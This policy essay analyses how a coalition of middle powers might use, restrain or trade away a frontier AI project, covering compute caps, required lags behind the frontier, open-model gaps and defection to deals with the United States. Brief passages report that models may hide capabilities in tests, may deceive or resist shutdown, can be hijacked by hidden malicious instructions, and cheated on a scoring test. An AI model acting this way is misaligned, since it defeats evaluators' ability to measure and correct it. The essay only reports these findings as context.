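*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the obstacles it describes would also affect a bloc. First, a government that AI has made much stronger may break its promise because it has much more to gain by doing so. Second, a sincere promise from today's leaders is weak evidence of what their successors will do. A bloc of a dozen democracies would go through several elections during any long project.

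Public promises are of limited help. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. They see more potential in steps that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break, but most of the strongest such steps depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### What could a bloc give up?

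Inspectors could watch American and Soviet crews destroy missiles, but an AI model's weights are a file, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the bloc had already released the weights openly, it could not withdraw them. The bloc's researchers would also still know how they trained the model, and some might take that knowledge to OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The know-how to build weapons also outlasts arms agreements. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. Rebuilding a missile force after such a test takes years, but a hidden copy of a model could be back in use within hours.

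A bloc could more plausibly give up its next training run, along with control over the chips needed for it. Members would keep the model they had and agree not to train a stronger one. Stopping would be easier because companies and public services would lose nothing they already used. The deal would also suit the leaders in AI, who would keep their better models.

A bloc might still build a frontier model too late to bargain with it. Leicht guessed that his $500 billion project would take about two years from launch to produce one, and Europe took six years from approving the Ariane rocket to flying it. A frontier model also loses its bargaining value quickly, because a better one soon replaces it. A bloc that caught up and then spent two years negotiating would have to keep racing during the talks to have something to trade.

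### Would the leaders pay?

While the United States and China are racing, neither has much reason to offer a distant third developer anything in return for stopping. Refusing to sell the bloc chips would also be easier for Washington than making a deal. If the bloc threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment in response, its leverage would come from the supply chain, and it would hardly need its own frontier model.

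The bloc's restraint becomes more valuable once the leaders want a limit themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement, signed by NATO's members and China, that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. The event most likely to end the agreement is a country outside it acquiring enough chips to train at the cap, which would put that country roughly level with the leaders. Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build.

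In that situation the agreement's members would have good reason to bring the bloc in, even if it had never trained a frontier model, because chips, electricity and a capable team would be enough to make it a potential problem. But the United States and China would have to want an agreement first. The bloc could demand more in return for joining and perhaps improve the terms, which is a much smaller role than forcing two unwilling powers to slow down.

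### Preparing without training

A conditional build plan is meant to keep the project's bargaining value while avoiding most of its momentum. The members would pay for sites, power connections, security and a research team, and might train smaller models to gain experience. They would delay the frontier training run until a fixed date and start it only if the United States and China had refused specified limits. Like NATO's 1979 decision, the plan would combine a threat with an offer and a deadline.

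Delaying the training run makes limits easier to verify, as the history of MIRVs illustrates. An agreement not to train a model is easier to check than an agreement to delete one, because training requires a large, visible data centre, while a supposedly deleted model could survive as a hidden copy. Waiting also keeps the bloc closer to Volpe's zone, before it has a finished product and millions of users. The nearest AI equivalent to being able to make nuclear material is probably having a powered cluster of chips and a team that has already trained a competent model, though AI has no technical threshold as clear as that one.

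The threat would be weaker than if the bloc planned to build straight away. Leading developers learn a lot from each large training run, so a team that has only trained smaller models may not be able to reach the frontier on demand. Each month of delay could also leave it further behind. Unused chips lose value, and a finance minister would struggle to defend billions of euros of idle equipment. If the bloc rented the chips to companies or used them for public services, it would begin to create customers who would make the computing capacity hard to trade away.

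When the deadline came, some members might also want to start training because the leaders had offered too little, while others might want to extend the talks or save the money. NATO faced similar doubts in 1979, but the United States was building the missiles and could press the allies to go ahead. A middle-power bloc would have no member in that position. It could make its threat more credible by approving the money in advance and letting the training run begin automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it, but this rule would also make the run harder to stop for a good reason.

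Some preparation would be useful even if the bloc never built anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware, invest in ways to monitor chips and learn more about what developers' systems can do. These steps would make it possible to halt development later. The paper also recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, so a bloc that hoped for international limits would have a reason not to build a rival supply chain.

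### What limits could it ask for?

A cap on training compute is the most obvious demand. Finke proposes a five-year cap, extendable by two years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Better algorithms and data would still improve models under the cap, so it would slow progress without stopping it. A cap near the size of today's largest training runs would also let a bloc with enough chips catch up with the leaders. Washington and Beijing might suspect that this was the real purpose of the proposal.

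A cap on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but a developer could hide a model's abilities during tests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that such a cap would need evaluations that developers could not cheat, and that these would be very hard to build. The paper also discusses giving states a veto over one another's AI development. It says they would be expected to use it rarely, but states that are behind could threaten a veto unless the leaders slowed down or shared their technology. It's hard to see why the United States would grant a veto to a bloc that had not yet trained a frontier model.

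The bloc could instead trade its separate project for a place in a larger one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led allied partnership that would gradually absorb private companies and national developers, reducing frontier projects from perhaps four to one. This would ease competition among allies and give members some share in the result. But it would put the United States in charge, which many supporters of a bloc want to avoid, and China would still be a rival.

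Smaller requests would better suit a bloc's limited leverage. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. A bloc could ask to join that exchange, offer the same information about its own sites, and promise to delay its training run while the exchange continued. The United States and China might agree, because they would give up little. The bloc's members would have to decide whether joining was worth tens of billions of dollars in preparation, when the signatories of the Call for Control asked for something similar at almost no cost.

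## Could a bloc be bound to stay behind the frontier?

A bloc that never meant to lead would have no need to trade its models away. Its members could agree at the start to stay behind the United States and China, which would give them some independence without a contest for first place. The agreement would have to define "behind", and it could do so in four ways:

- a fixed cap on computing power for training
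- a fixed cap on what the bloc's models can do
- a required lag behind the best model that anyone has released
- a ban on certain kinds of system, such as agents that carry out long tasks on their own

### Fixed caps

A cap on computing power is the easiest limit to check, because auditors from the member states could read the bloc's own records of how many chips a training run used and for how long. The members might set the cap at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

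The trouble is that developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number:

| Model | Release | Calculations in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
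| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A cap of 10²⁵ operations on training compute would have ruled out GPT-4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model that scores 22 points higher. Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi far more efficient. Auditors could also miss computing power that contributed indirectly. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the small one's total doesn't include the computing power used to train the large one.

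A cap on capability would be much harder to check. Suppose the members set the cap at 150, GPT-5's score, and asked an independent institute to test each new model. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. The institute could not say with confidence whether such a model broke the rule.

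According to Globaia, a group that charts the data, Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. Members could agree to keep using one version, but old tests stop distinguishing good models from better ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared five models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and all of them scored at least 97% on one set of school mathematics problems.

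Scores also depend on the prompts testers use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, did 5–10% worse in mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer. A developer that wanted to stay under a cap could withhold its best prompts. An overall score can also hide a particular strength. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old American model overall, but level with a four-month-old one in cyber skills. Testers can only measure a model that already exists, so the bloc would already have the forbidden model by the time they found a breach.

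### What a required lag means

The members might agree to a required lag, under which they would never release a model better than the best one available twelve months earlier, so they wouldn't have to choose a permanent numerical limit. Anyone could roughly check compliance from public test results, although uncertainty in the scores would still cause arguments.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a bloc twelve months behind the frontier would score about 14 points lower. Another measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a bloc twelve months behind could handle tasks one eighth as long, or two hours when the leaders' models could handle sixteen.

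| Required lag | Points behind | Task length compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | One half |
| 6 months | 7.5 | About one third |
| 12 months | 15 | One eighth |
| 24 months | 30 | One sixty-fourth |

These conversions are rough because progress comes in jumps. The best model of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 on Globaia's chart of the index. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about 153. A bloc twelve months behind would therefore have trailed by about 20 points that month, rather than the 15 expected from the trend.

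The lag can fail even if nobody cheats on the tests. If the rule covers only releases, the bloc could train a frontier model and withhold it. A rule against training such a model would close that loophole, but developers would have to predict how good a model would be before training it. The real lag can also be larger than the members agreed to if the leaders keep their strongest systems for internal use, because the bloc then has to stay behind the weaker models that the leaders sell.

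A pause by the leaders is the most serious case. If the United States and China stopped for a year, a rule that set the lag in months would let the bloc catch up by the end of it, while a rule that required the bloc to stay at least 15 points below the best released model would keep it behind. The two rules look almost identical while the frontier is moving, so the members could easily choose the wrong one.

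### A ceiling that rises with the frontier

The next table compares a twelve-month lag with a fixed cap of 153, assuming the frontier keeps gaining 15 points a year from its November 2026 level.

| November | Frontier | Limit with a 12-month lag | Limit with a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 174 | 153 | 153 |
| 2027 | 189 | 174 | 153 |
| 2028 | 204 | 189 | 153 |

The one-year lag would allow the bloc to release a model by November 2027 as capable as the world's best in November 2026. If the frontier becomes dangerous enough to threaten everyone, the bloc may reach the same level a year later. A ceiling set relative to the frontier therefore limits how much the bloc adds to the race, but not how dangerous its models become.

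Models that trail the frontier can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that CAISI tested. Developers had published security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. In the same month Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identified GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model at such tasks.

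The delay still has some value. According to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the gap between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best systems time to prepare. Under a twelve-month lag, a bloc could not release a model as capable as Mythos until April 2027, a year after Anthropic began sharing Mythos with defenders. But AISI also says the risk from openly releasing a dangerous model is irreversible, so a bloc that published its models' weights would be relying on defenders to finish preparing before the release.

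### How far behind are open models already?

A lag behind the frontier only makes sense in comparison with the models anyone can download for free. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in one passage that open models trailed closed ones by three months, and in another that the gap was more than six months. Newer estimates differ by about as much.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one of the latest estimates, looked for the date when a closed model first matched the score of today's best open one. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Britain's AISI had made its own estimate for cyber skills, reported in August in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

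| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Semafor, reporting AISI | August 2026 | Best open models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

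The choice of tests explains part of the spread. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the leading American models at mathematics and science questions. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its developer had rated it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on this test. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

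Measuring a lag in months can also make the gap look small. The four-month lag Epoch reported in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

The gap may be about to grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind, because the United States had restricted their use of rented chips and American companies had made distillation harder. That is a forecast, and Raschka's December figure gives little sign of it so far. (His 93 days had been 64 when Kimi's weights came out, but such a lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.)

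Since most of the leading open models are Chinese, the table also roughly indicates how long the required lag should be. A twelve-month lag would keep the bloc well behind China on every estimate, but a three-month lag might put it level with China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer adds danger by closing the gap between the two leaders.

### What would a slower bloc add?

A bloc twelve months behind the frontier would be offering its citizens a model worse than those they could download for free. Few companies would choose the bloc's model for its abilities, so it would have to be useful in other ways.

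One use for a trailing model is insurance. If open releases stopped, or the United States banned Chinese models, members would still have a working model and people who knew how to train the next one. A trailing model that members control can also be more useful than a better one controlled by somebody else. When Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, suffered a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used a GLM model for its defence instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

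A public body could also compete on safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests in which the start-up Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to process. Within fifteen attempts, the attacks compromised an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. A public body that competed on reliability could serve hospitals and ministries that want to run a model on their own computers. But a model that is closed or near the frontier does not necessarily behave well. In a separate test of whether models cheat to get a good score, Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases.

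The bloc might not need to train a model from scratch for either purpose. It could download the best open models, keep copies, and spend its money on making them harder to manipulate. This would be much cheaper than a full follower project and would add almost nothing to the race. But the bloc would depend on Chinese and American developers for each new generation of models, and a fault that a developer hid in the weights might remain after the bloc's changes.

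### The blueprint's four objections

Abecassis and colleagues accept that open models may be adequate for many commercial purposes, but give four reasons why neither adopting them nor "fast-following" is enough.

Open models often come with licence conditions. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, bans most military uses. Epoch lists several strong Chinese models as unrestricted, and nobody can switch off a copy that a government already has. But conditions are getting stricter. According to @IT, which summarises work by the analysts RedMonk, Kimi's developer tightened its terms between K2 and K3, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest recent model. A bloc that trained its own models would not face these conditions.

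They also worry that governments will stop the release of open models once these become dangerous, and that the gap will then widen. Some of this has begun. Meta has moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and in July 2026 the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading American laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes that they release these models on a regular schedule in return for protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. But 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and Amazon released the open model Ergo on 1 December. Companies are still releasing open models a year after the blueprint came out, but a government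 planning for the next decade can't assume that they will continue.

The third objection is that the large fixed cost of training could let a few leading companies take most of the market. Abecassis and colleagues cite the $500 billion Stargate plan as a sign that investors expect lasting advantages. Investors can be wrong, and prices suggest that the advantages may not last. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of corporate use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, though OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most companies can. If the leaders do take most of the market, a bloc that spent far more to reach the frontier late would suffer too.

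Finally, they argue that following costs more than it appears to, because the leaders earn money that pays for their next models, the followers' whole economy works with inferior tools, and governments have to keep paying subsidies. But a bloc that chased the frontier would need larger subsidies, and the damage to the economy would be modest if companies could keep buying American models and kept the bloc's own as a reserve. RedMonk judges that open models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026, though that depends on the job.

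Their strongest point is that if AI systems become better than people at AI research, a year's lag could mean a gap much larger than 15 points. A follower bloc has no good answer to this, and its members would have to accept that their insurance would cover less when they needed it most.

### A different kind of system

The bloc could ban the kinds of system the leaders build and still do advanced research. The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint and founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to work on what he calls "Scientist AI".

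Most leading laboratories train their models to act, rewarding them for completing tasks. Bengio and his colleagues argue that this can produce systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so helps them reach their goals. The Scientist AI they propose would have no goals of its own and would only explain and predict. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. It could help researchers design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for somebody else's agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

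This would suit a bloc that wanted to slow the race, because a good guardrail would help American and Chinese developers without competing for most of their customers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a public laboratory that could make room for such work by reserving at least a quarter of its computing power and staff spending for basic research, including designs with mathematical limits on what a system can do. The plan does not ban agents, however, and Abecassis and colleagues want models that are good at planning.

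Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on agents by examining how developers trained a model and testing whether it could carry out long tasks. But a user could easily turn a compliant model into an agent afterwards by writing a short program that queries the model for the step most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that step, and repeats the process. This agent would work better the more accurate the model's predictions were. To prevent this, the bloc would have to control who could use the model and how, which would be impossible if it published the weights.

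The ban also conflicts with a required lag. Bengio has said a guardrail needs to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. A Scientist AI that had to stay a year behind would be poor at evaluating the newest American agents, so the bloc might need an exception for it. Leaders would have some reason to be sceptical if the bloc said it wanted to build frontier systems only for safety.

### Would the ceiling survive a shock?

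A ceiling on the capability of the bloc's models would come under pressure after a sudden loss, such as another order like the one of June 2026, a war, or an attack that a better model could have stopped. Ministers would then have to explain why they had chosen to own an inferior system. Governments could make the ceiling harder to lift through voting rules or conditions on funding, but they could also agree to change those terms later.

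Current plans aim to keep the frontier within reach. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "reach and then track or even surpass" it. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. It wants the laboratory to be equipped to "one day responsibly push the envelope" of the most advanced systems, even if it doesn't start at the frontier. Washington and Beijing could reasonably regard either project as a frontier programme that has not started yet.

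The EU's planned computing capacity helps estimate how quickly a follower could catch up with the frontier. The blueprint projects that the EU will have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (a fair assumption for Nvidia's H100), a site with 100,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations a day.

| Training run | One site | Five sites together |
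|---|---|---|
| A cap of 10²⁵ calculations | 3 days | Less than a day |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 145 days | 29 days |
| A leading run in 2028 | About 5.5 years | About 13 months |

The last row assumes that computing power grows as fast as the cost of training does in the blueprint's projections, almost fourteenfold between 2025 and 2028. Newer chips would shorten all these times, while training across several sites and running the necessary experiments would lengthen them. A bloc that respected the cap could therefore break it within days, but it would take much longer to match the leaders unless it kept buying chips. This makes growth in the bloc's computing power a better warning sign than its existence.

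Japan has faced a similar suspicion for decades. It holds more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium from its civil nuclear programme on its own territory. International inspectors treat eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so in principle the stock could supply about a thousand. Japan also has excellent engineers and rockets that can put satellites into orbit. Estimates of how long it would need to build a weapon range from months to several years. China regularly complains about the plutonium, but Japan has never built a bomb.

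Japan is good evidence that a state can have most of what it needs to build nuclear weapons and still hold back. But it has had strong reasons to hold back, including public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, above all, American protection. Its plutonium is also under international inspection, and turning it into a weapon would require work that has no civil purpose. By contrast, a bloc's chips could switch from running public services to training a frontier model without any physical change.

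American protection is the most awkward part of the comparison. Japan can do without nuclear weapons partly because it trusts the United States to use its own on Japan's behalf. The equivalent for an AI bloc would be reliable access to the best American models. Members with that access would have little reason to exceed their ceiling, but they would also have had much less reason to form a bloc.

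## Would members leave for bilateral deals with leading firms?

A government that could get reliable access to American models on its own would have less reason to join a bloc, and a government already in one might leave. Defection means leaving a coalition, or breaking its common position, for a better separate deal. Economists have studied defection mostly in environmental agreements, where every country gains when others cut pollution, whether or not it cuts its own.

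### Why only four states out of ten cooperate

The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that nobody can force a country to join a treaty and that members can withdraw. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying than by leaving.

Suppose ten states are considering some restraint on AI, such as enforcing strict testing rules against American developers or holding back exports of chipmaking machines. Each state that accepts the restraint loses 3.5 but gives all ten states, itself included, a safety benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1, so no state acts alone. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

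An agreement among all ten states would still break down, because a state that left would gain 9 from the other nine's restraint without having to restrain itself. Members would have the same incentive to leave until only four remained. If one of those four left, the other three would each gain 3 from the agreement but lose 3.5 by restraining themselves, so they would give up and the state that had left would gain nothing.

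| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The stable coalition therefore has four members. Each gains 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gains 4. The total gain is 26, compared with 65 if all ten took part.

A company or government could end the restraint by offering just one member something worth more than 0.5. The other three would then give up restraint without being offered anything. Threatening one member with a loss of more than 0.5 would work just as well, and whoever made the threat would lose nothing if the member gave in.

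The coalition's one protection is that if a member left, an outsider would have a reason to take its place, because it would gain 0.5 instead of nothing. But this works only if states are interchangeable. Another country could sign a declaration in Canada's place, but a plan that relied on ASML's machines would need the Netherlands.

Discouragingly, the stable coalition in this example is larger when cooperation is worth less. If restraint costs 8.5, nine states form a stable coalition, but even full cooperation would bring each state only 1.5. If restraint costs 1.5, full cooperation would bring each state 8.5, but the stable coalition has just two members. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) describe a consensus that stable coalitions are small, except possibly when the benefits of cooperating are also small, but they point out that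 this consensus rests on examples with particular formulas.

The example is harsh because its states are identical and decide only once. If governments dealt with each other repeatedly, a patient one might stay because it expected the agreement to collapse if it left. A rival coalition makes stability harder to achieve. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, members must then also prefer their own coalition to the rival. A middle-power bloc would have two rivals, the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO.

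### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and set up funds for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, which the company presented as a way to support American leadership in AI.

The United Arab Emirates came first. That month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Under a related agreement with Washington, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones so that chips would not be diverted to other countries. The second promise restricts the UAE's decisions about who may obtain the technology, but leaves it free to regulate the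 safety of models.

Norway gave up less. Under Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker planned a data centre near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips, where OpenAI would rent capacity. Norway mainly contributed cheap hydroelectric power and a cold climate. Fourteen months later, Norway's prime minister helped launch the Call for Control, so the project evidently did not stop him from asking for more oversight of companies like OpenAI.

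Some deals are much smaller. Estonia arranged for secondary schools to use ChatGPT, and the German software company SAP announced a service with OpenAI for Germany's public sector. No government would leave a coalition for a school licence, but a government that relies on a company's products has more to lose in a dispute with that company.

A member that left a safety coalition to join one of the large projects would also speed up the race by giving OpenAI more computing power.

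### Who received Mythos

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to about fifty organisations, most of them American. The only known recipient outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate.

In early June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries access to Mythos. Citing the Financial Times, Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* names fourteen of the countries, including Canada, Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and India. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

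Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause enormous damage if attackers broke into it, and required them to meet security conditions before using Mythos. Access was valuable, since the first fifty partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. No government is known to have promised anything about its laws or alliances in return for access.

The access could still weaken a coalition, because most of it went to companies. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the memory in AI chips, were both on the list. If South Korea withheld that memory to press for limits on AI, two of its largest companies would risk losing a tool that protects their systems.

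The June cut-off soon showed that Anthropic could not guarantee access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost its access while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version.

### Memoranda and technology deals

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The companies agreed to explore uses of their models in public services and to work with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also agreed to consider investing in British data centres. The government offered cooperation and a possible route to public contracts. Neither memorandum is legally binding, so Parliament could still regulate the companies.

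Agreements with the US government go further. In autumn 2025 the United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. All three promise joint research and closer cooperation on AI, and the Japanese and Korean texts also commit both sides to "pro-innovation" AI policy. These deals are not binding either, but that December the United States suspended the British one because it was unhappy with progress in trade talks. Its complaints included Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The United States can therefore use a deal to press a partner over regulation even if the text sets no formal limits on regulation.

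Trade agreements contain clearer restrictions. In November 2025 South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. A month earlier Malaysia had signed an agreement requiring it to consult the United States before making a digital trade deal with another country if the deal jeopardised essential American interests. A similar clause in a Canadian or Japanese agreement could give Washington a say in whether Canada or Japan joined a bloc.

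The San Francisco Declaration is less explicit. Its text, as published in Tulsa Today, calls for coordinated efforts against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions". The signatories probably had China in mind, but those words would also describe a coalition withholding chipmaking machines from American developers. A member could hardly sign both the declaration and an agreement to withhold the machines without contradicting itself.

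### Which governments signed the Call and have other deals?

Of the twenty countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control at its launch, eight belong to Pax Silica themselves, and five more are tied to it only through the EU, which is also a member. The other seven have no tie to Pax Silica: Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. The table compares the signatures published by the President of the Republic of Finland with the membership list in The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* and the deals described above. It omits signatories whose only tie is EU membership.

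| Signatory of the Call | In Pax Silica | On the reported Mythos list | Other announced project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | |
| Canada | No | Yes | |
| Estonia | Through the EU | No | ChatGPT in schools |
| European Commission | Yes, as the EU | Yes, through ENISA | |
| Finland | Yes | No | |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | OpenAI service with SAP |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Data centres involving Nvidia |
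| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | |
| Norway | Yes | No | Stargate Norway |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Anthropic office |
| Spain | Through the EU | Yes | |
| UAE | Yes | No | Stargate UAE |

So far these ties have not stopped governments from asking for international oversight. At the Pax Silica summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as The National reported. Three months later, eight of his partners asked for mandatory testing. However, the Call required them to give up almost nothing, and the worked example predicts trouble only when restraint requires giving up a lot.

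The evidence that Technology Prosperity Deals kept countries out of the Call is at most suggestive. Britain, Japan and South Korea all had such deals and stayed out at its launch, but France stayed out without one, and the UAE signed despite depending on American chips. Britain and Japan also signed the Paris Declaration in November.

Later commitments may test these governments harder. Australia, Singapore and the UAE have signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration. The Tribune reported that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration the week after its launch. The declaration's signatories plan to jointly list critical AI technologies that need more protection, so members would work with Washington on the parts of the supply chain that a bloc might use for leverage.

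### How Kazakhstan joined both sides

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the opening of the conference there and spoke second. Tokayev also signed the Call for Control in September.

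Kazakhstan gets something different from each relationship. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia for up to $10 billion of investment in a "data centre valley". Pax Silica offers it a place in the AI supply chain, and WAICO offers it a voice in setting standards. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials. In return, Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity, as Business Standard explains.

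In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described American pressure on the country to choose, but Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups in late October. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

Other governments are hedging too. Indonesia, a WAICO member, wants to work with both sides, and Singapore says it is considering joining WAICO. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, but the kingdom also has a deal for Nvidia chips.

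Hedging makes sense for these governments because the superpowers offer more when they compete. But it would make them unreliable members of a safety coalition, since they could use their membership to get a better offer elsewhere. Kazakhstan's behavior is weak evidence of what Canada or Germany would do, because Kazakhstan borders China, has no military alliance with the United States and makes none of the core technology it wants. A close American ally would find it much harder to join WAICO without damaging its other ties with Washington.

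### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave way to US pressure over its digital services tax. The tax, introduced in 2024 and backdated to 2022, took 3% of the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. Canada dropped it on 29 June 2025, a day before the first payments were due and two days after President Trump ended trade talks. The talks then resumed.

Canada gained little from the concession. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. In October Trump broke off the talks again over an anti-tariff television advertisement paid for by the province of Ontario.

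Canada gave in alone, not as a defector from a coalition. In 2023 it had refused to join more than 130 countries in extending a freeze on new digital taxes while they negotiated a global solution. Its tax resembled those of France, Italy and Spain, but the four countries had no agreement to defend their taxes together. Giving in was not inevitable, since Britain kept its own 2% tax in the trade deal it reached with the United States in May 2025.

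A closer precedent came the same weekend, on 28 June, when the G7 countries, including Canada, France, Germany and Japan, agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of a global minimum tax. In return, the United States dropped a proposed tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. This time the governments acted together and still gave up part of a common position, though they got more in return than Canada did alone.

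Canada has since tried to become less dependent. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Ottawa will invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. If other members also invested in their own companies, they could end up with the separate national champions that a bloc is supposed to replace.

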